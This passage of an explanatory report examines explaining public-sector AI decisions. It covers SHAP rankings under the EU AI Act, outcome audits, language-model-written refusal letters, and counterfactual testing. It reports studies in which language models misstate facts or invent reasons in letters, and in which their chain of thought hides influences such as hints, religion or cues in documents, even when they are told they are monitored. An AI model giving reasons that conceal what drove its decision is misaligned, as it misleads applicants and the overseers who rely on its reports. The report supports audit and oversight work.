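| RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build if-then rules | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranks first for the instructions and human oversight that Articles 13 and 14 require (0.84) and for technical documentation under Article 11 (0.76). The Article 11 ranking excludes LIME and Anchors because they explain only single cases, and the documentation must describe the whole model before launch.

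The marks are judgments. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. The ranking stayed the same when they shifted the legal weights by up to 0.2, but that check didn't vary the marks. If SHAP got 3 instead of 5 for the two faithfulness properties, its score would fall to 0.67 and Anchors would rank above it. Lower marks are plausible because the top marks are for exact SHAP values, and the researchers accept that approximations can be less faithful.

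The bigger problem is that the scores rate how well a method describes a model, whereas Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. SHAP's score of 0.80 doesn't cover the threshold or the caseworker's part. The researchers say that the scores don't prove compliance, and they left out models that can be understood without a post hoc method. The ranking might help an engineer choose between post hoc methods, but a supervisor shouldn't accept it as evidence that an organisation has complied with the law.

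In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues reduce 17 published criteria for explanations to six: faithfulness, robustness, intuitiveness (whether lay people understand the explanation), verifiability (whether an expert can check it against what is already known), actionability and scalability. Faithfulness matters to everyone, but the other priorities depend on who needs the explanation, so the paper gives no single ranking. An affected person mainly needs an explanation that is intuitive and actionable, while an auditor needs one that is verifiable.

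This is a more sensible way to choose, although the paper is short and doesn't test its scheme on users. Whether people have a way to object was one of the criteria it dropped, because that belongs to the whole system and not to the explanation method. The reasoning is sound, but an explanation could then do well on all six criteria in an office that never reconsiders a refusal.

### Testing the results instead

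Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, by Jessica Newman, argues that explanations build trust only alongside testing, evaluation and accountability. In 2020, students in England protested in the streets after learning that a simple algorithm had set their exam grades partly by their schools' past results, which favoured richer schools. Newman also thinks users shouldn't have to work out for themselves whether a system is acceptable, and calls for independent audits and updated liability rules.

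An outcome audit of the loan office could start with figures like these, which are invented:

| | New to the city | Longer-term residents |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 700 |
| Refused | 180 (60%) | 210 (30%) |
| Borrowers who scored 50 to 54 | 40 | 100 |
| Of these, repaid | 36 (90%) | 75 (75%) |

The formula probably scores newcomers too low, because the last row shows that they repaid more often than other borrowers with almost the same scores. The refusal rates alone don't show that the formula is unfair, since newcomers might be riskier. With only 40 newcomers in the last row, some of the gap in repayment could be chance, and the supervisor might ask for another year of data.

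The auditor needs no explanation of any individual score, and no access to the model's code, to find out whom the model gets wrong.

Audits have gaps too. They can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid unless the office lends to a small random sample of those who scored 45 to 49 and accepts that some won't repay. The auditor also has to know which group each applicant belongs to, which the office may never have recorded, and has to think of comparing those groups. In the Dutch student-grant case, nobody made the right comparison for more than ten years.

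Explanations and documents can help guide an audit. A supervisor who reads that each year at an address is worth three points, or that the training data contained few newcomers, knows to compare newcomers with long-term residents. If the audit then finds a gap, the three points are the first thing to check, and the office can remove them and rescore the old applications. With a black-box model, an attribution could suggest which inputs to examine.

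An audit can't settle whether a hardship fund should favour people with higher incomes, even if they repay more often. The director has to defend that choice to the council. A bad audit result also changes nothing unless someone has the power to act on it. Newman points to the *Loomis* case in Wisconsin, in which neither a criminal risk score's lack of explanation nor its possible racial bias counted as a violation of due process.

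## Do explanations written by language models close the gap?

A language model can answer an official's question in ordinary sentences, which a table of attributions can't do. An office could let the loan formula decide and have the language model put the result into words, or it could have the language model read the application, make the decision and write its own reasons. The office can check an explanation of the formula's decision against the calculation, but it has no such calculation when the language model decides, so it should trust the model's reasons much less until somebody has tested them.

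### Turning attributions into a letter

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe the usual steps:

1. A scoring model makes a prediction about a person, and SHAP calculates how much each feature contributed.
2. Software selects the features with the largest contributions, positive or negative.
3. The software puts these into a prompt, with the person's details, averages for accepted applicants, the decision threshold and instructions on content and style.
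4. The language model writes the explanation.

Adding the threshold fixes one of the worst omissions of a bare attribution. The averages help too, as long as they come from the same group as the SHAP baseline. Otherwise the refused applicant could read in her letter both that four years at her address counted against her and that people with two years got the loan.

Van den Bulck and colleagues cite earlier work in which lay people and experts preferred these explanations to raw SHAP output and found them easier to understand. *NEURON* (2026), which presents a clinical system, reports scores of 0.81 for written explanations and 0.56 for raw SHAP output on criteria meant to reflect what people need. Neither result shows that readers make better decisions. In the British credit experiment, the people most satisfied with their explanation made the worst judgments.

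The accuracy of an explanation depends heavily on which language model writes it. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education, and compared the explanations with the SHAP output.

| Language model | Feature values correct | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
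| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Most errors of direction presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal, which the researchers call a "plausible falsehood". The two small models misrepresented more than half of the favourable features in this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misrepresented 3%. In some cases all of the top three features favoured the person, so the prompt contained no obvious reason for the bad result. Two of the models then made one up, telling students who had never failed a class that their record showed past difficulties.

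Such errors can affect some groups more than others. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the model got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men.

Even the most accurate models treated groups differently. When the prompt disclosed race, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's letters to non-white law school applicants included a disclaimer that race and gender had played no part, compared with 12% of its letters to white applicants. The letters were limited to 250 words, so the disclaimers left less room for facts about the applicant. Withholding race mostly solved this problem, but it didn't stop the smaller models' factual errors.

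All five models are less capable than today's best, so an office that pays for a current model will probably get fewer errors. But an office that wants to keep applicants' data on its own computers may have to settle for a small model.

Software can catch many of these mistakes before a letter goes out. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) started with 100 explanations, of which about 30 misstated a feature's rank, direction or value. A language model extracted these details from each text, ordinary code compared them with the SHAP table, and the language model then revised the text. After two rounds, 3 explanations still had errors. When the researchers also asked for smoother writing, the explanations ranked features by importance less accurately on four of the five datasets.

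### What −12 doesn't say

Suppose the office gives a language model the applicant's SHAP values, including the −12 for missed payments. It writes:

"Your three missed payments suggest that you have difficulty managing your money, which makes you less likely to repay a loan."

The numbers support only a much narrower statement: "The formula gave you 12 points fewer for missed payments than last year's average applicant, who had missed one." The fluent version adds a cause for the missed payments, although she may have been in hospital or the office may have recorded them by mistake. It also claims that poor money management makes her less likely to repay. A SHAP value can't support that claim, though repayment records might.

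This sentence would pass He and Martens's check, because the feature, its direction and its value are correct. Better instructions may not solve the problem either. Van den Bulck and colleagues describe these explanations as story-like accounts that link features to the decision through cause and effect, so causal language is part of the design.

A language model can overstate a counterfactual in the same way. If the finding is that an applicant would have passed with no missed payments, the model might write "Pay your bills on time and you will qualify next time", which is a much stronger claim.

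The office hardly needs a language model to explain a formula with three features. A fixed letter with blanks for her values, the comparison figures and the threshold would be duller, but it would never contain an invented reason.

### When the language model decides

Suppose the office gives the language model the application and the scheme's rules and asks for a decision with reasons. Many recent models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not be an accurate record of how the model decided, though it is easy to read it as one.

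A language model produces both the decision and the reasons by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, so the reasons need not include everything that affected the decision. For example, an applicant's clumsy English might make the model more likely to write "refuse", and the model might then cite only her missed payments. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that such explanations can resemble human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion.

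Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested this on decisions much like the loan office's. Seven language models played loan officer for up to 2,500 synthetic applications. The researchers changed one detail at a time and measured:

effect = approval rate with the detail − approval rate without it

They reported a hidden influence if the effect was statistically significant and the model cited the detail in at most 30% of the responses where its decision flipped.

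Adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. The model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 decisions in 2,500, and mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. For two applications with identical finances, it treated the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Gemma 3 27B approved formally written applications 4.4 points more often. Five of the seven models favoured women, by about 2 to 3 points.

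These effects are small, and the models date from 2025. But an applicant who read either letter about the debt ratio would have had no reason to suspect that religion influenced the decision.

### How often does the working mention what changed the answer?

Most measurements use exam questions instead of loans. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered every question once without help and then again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a hint made the model switch to that answer, and another language model judged whether the first model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

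Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% of those presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

In a cruder keyword count, signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the workings but only 28.6% of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93% of its workings and none of its answers. This gap matters because an applicant would normally receive only the answer. The gap might be smaller in a refusal letter, since Young's models only had to choose an option, not justify it.

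These percentages depend on the test and the method of grading as well as on the model. Young notes that a 2025 study found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. His own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. According to *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%.

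A public office has a further reason to worry, because much of what it knows about a person is in documents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. Some clues were in the user's message, and others were in a document returned by a software tool. When a model followed the preference, its written reasoning was less likely to record that decision if the clue came from a document. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across the 15 models. The models also recorded the decision less often when a clue implied the preference than when it stated it outright. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help.

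If the same happens with case files, an old email showing that a caseworker distrusts the applicant could influence a decision without appearing in the model's written reasoning.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites research finding that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. Working out a household's benefit in eight steps may be such a task, but judging whether someone seems reliable probably isn't. Arcuschin and colleagues add that even necessary reasoning can leave out something that affected the result.

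An official may not see a model's written reasoning at all. The LessWrong post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on* reports that newer Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models tested show only a summary of their reasoning.

### Changing the application and asking again

A better test of a stated reason is whether it predicts what the model does when the facts change. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs such tests automatically. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. The system tested whether the names "max" and "min" in the code caused the error by replacing them with "a" and "b". The error then occurred in 1 of 30 attempts.

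A full investigation of one behaviour cost about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI system predict the results of these experiments. For now, running the experiment seems more reliable than examining a model's internal activity.

The loan office could do the same. Suppose the letter gives missed payments as the main reason. The office would run each version of the application 30 times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The results below are invented.

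| Change to the application | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| No missed payments | 25 |
| Income of €3,600 instead of €2,000 | 6 |
| Same facts in more formal language | 12 |

The letter is misleading. Removing the missed payments made almost no difference, while a higher income or a more formal style usually got her the loan. If no single change had mattered, the office would have had to try combinations, since two reasons can each be enough for a refusal.

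This test needs no access to the model's internals, so a supervisor could run it too. Its main weakness is that it covers only the details somebody thinks of changing. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest details to test, which broadens the coverage but can't make it complete.

### Supervisors remain cautious

Financial supervisors have not accepted explanations written by language models as a solution. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that secrecy about how developers train large language models may restrict the models to low-risk activities, which are unlikely to include refusing someone a hardship loan. They also cite Singapore's financial regulator, which found a general lack of established methods for explaining the output of generative AI. International guidance for insurance supervisors suggests considering a simpler model where the risk is high or the explanation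 tools have limitations.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that further training on relevant data, or supplying the documents an answer should rely on, can make language models more reliable. Both could reduce factual errors in a letter, but neither would establish that the stated reason was the real one.

Officials looking for evidence on government use of AI should check what kind of system a study examined, because a finding about risk scores may not apply to a language model that writes letters. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, reviewed recent, highly cited papers and found that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support.

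### Letting each person ask

The best argument for language models is that people could ask their own questions, since no single explanatory letter will satisfy an applicant, a caseworker and a director. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) draws on research that treats explanation as a conversation in which people who ask why something happened are implicitly asking why it happened rather than something else.

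Their program schedules hospital nurses under rules that carry penalties. Understaffing a shift adds a penalty of 5 points plus one for each missing nurse, so a night shift with one nurse instead of three adds 7. When someone asks why a nurse has a particular shift, the program works out a schedule in which she doesn't and checks which rules that schedule would break. The answer might be that the night shift would otherwise have been two nurses short. This answer is trustworthy because the program calculates it from the same rules it used to make the schedule.

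A language model could make this kind of system much easier to use. It would translate a person's question into a request that other software can carry out, and then put the result into words. He and Martens mention an existing system, TalkToModel, that lets people ask follow-up questions about explanations. At the loan office, the answers would have to come from several places:

| Question | Source of the answer |
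|---|---|
| Applicant: Would I have passed with no missed payments? | The formula, rerun with that change (52 points, so yes) |
| Caseworker: Does her file say why she missed them? | The documents, with the passage shown |
| Director: How many people with scores of 50 to 54 repay? | Repayment records |
| Supervisor: Does the office refuse newcomers more often? | Past decisions, counted by group |
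| Applicant: Why does a higher income help with a hardship loan? | The scheme's rules, or an official who answers for them |

For this to be sound, the office should show the source next to each answer and have software check every number and direction of effect against it. If the language model has no source, its reply should make that clear. Staff should read a sample of the conversations for causes and promises that aren't in the source, and check whether errors are more common for some groups of applicants. The office also needs to keep a record of each conversation so that applicants can prove they relied on a wrong answer.

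The last question in the table is where a language model's answer is most likely to sound right without having any authority. The answer could easily be that people with higher incomes are more likely to repay. That may be why the council chose the rule, but unless the council has said so, the applicant has only a plausible guess that nobody at the city has to defend.
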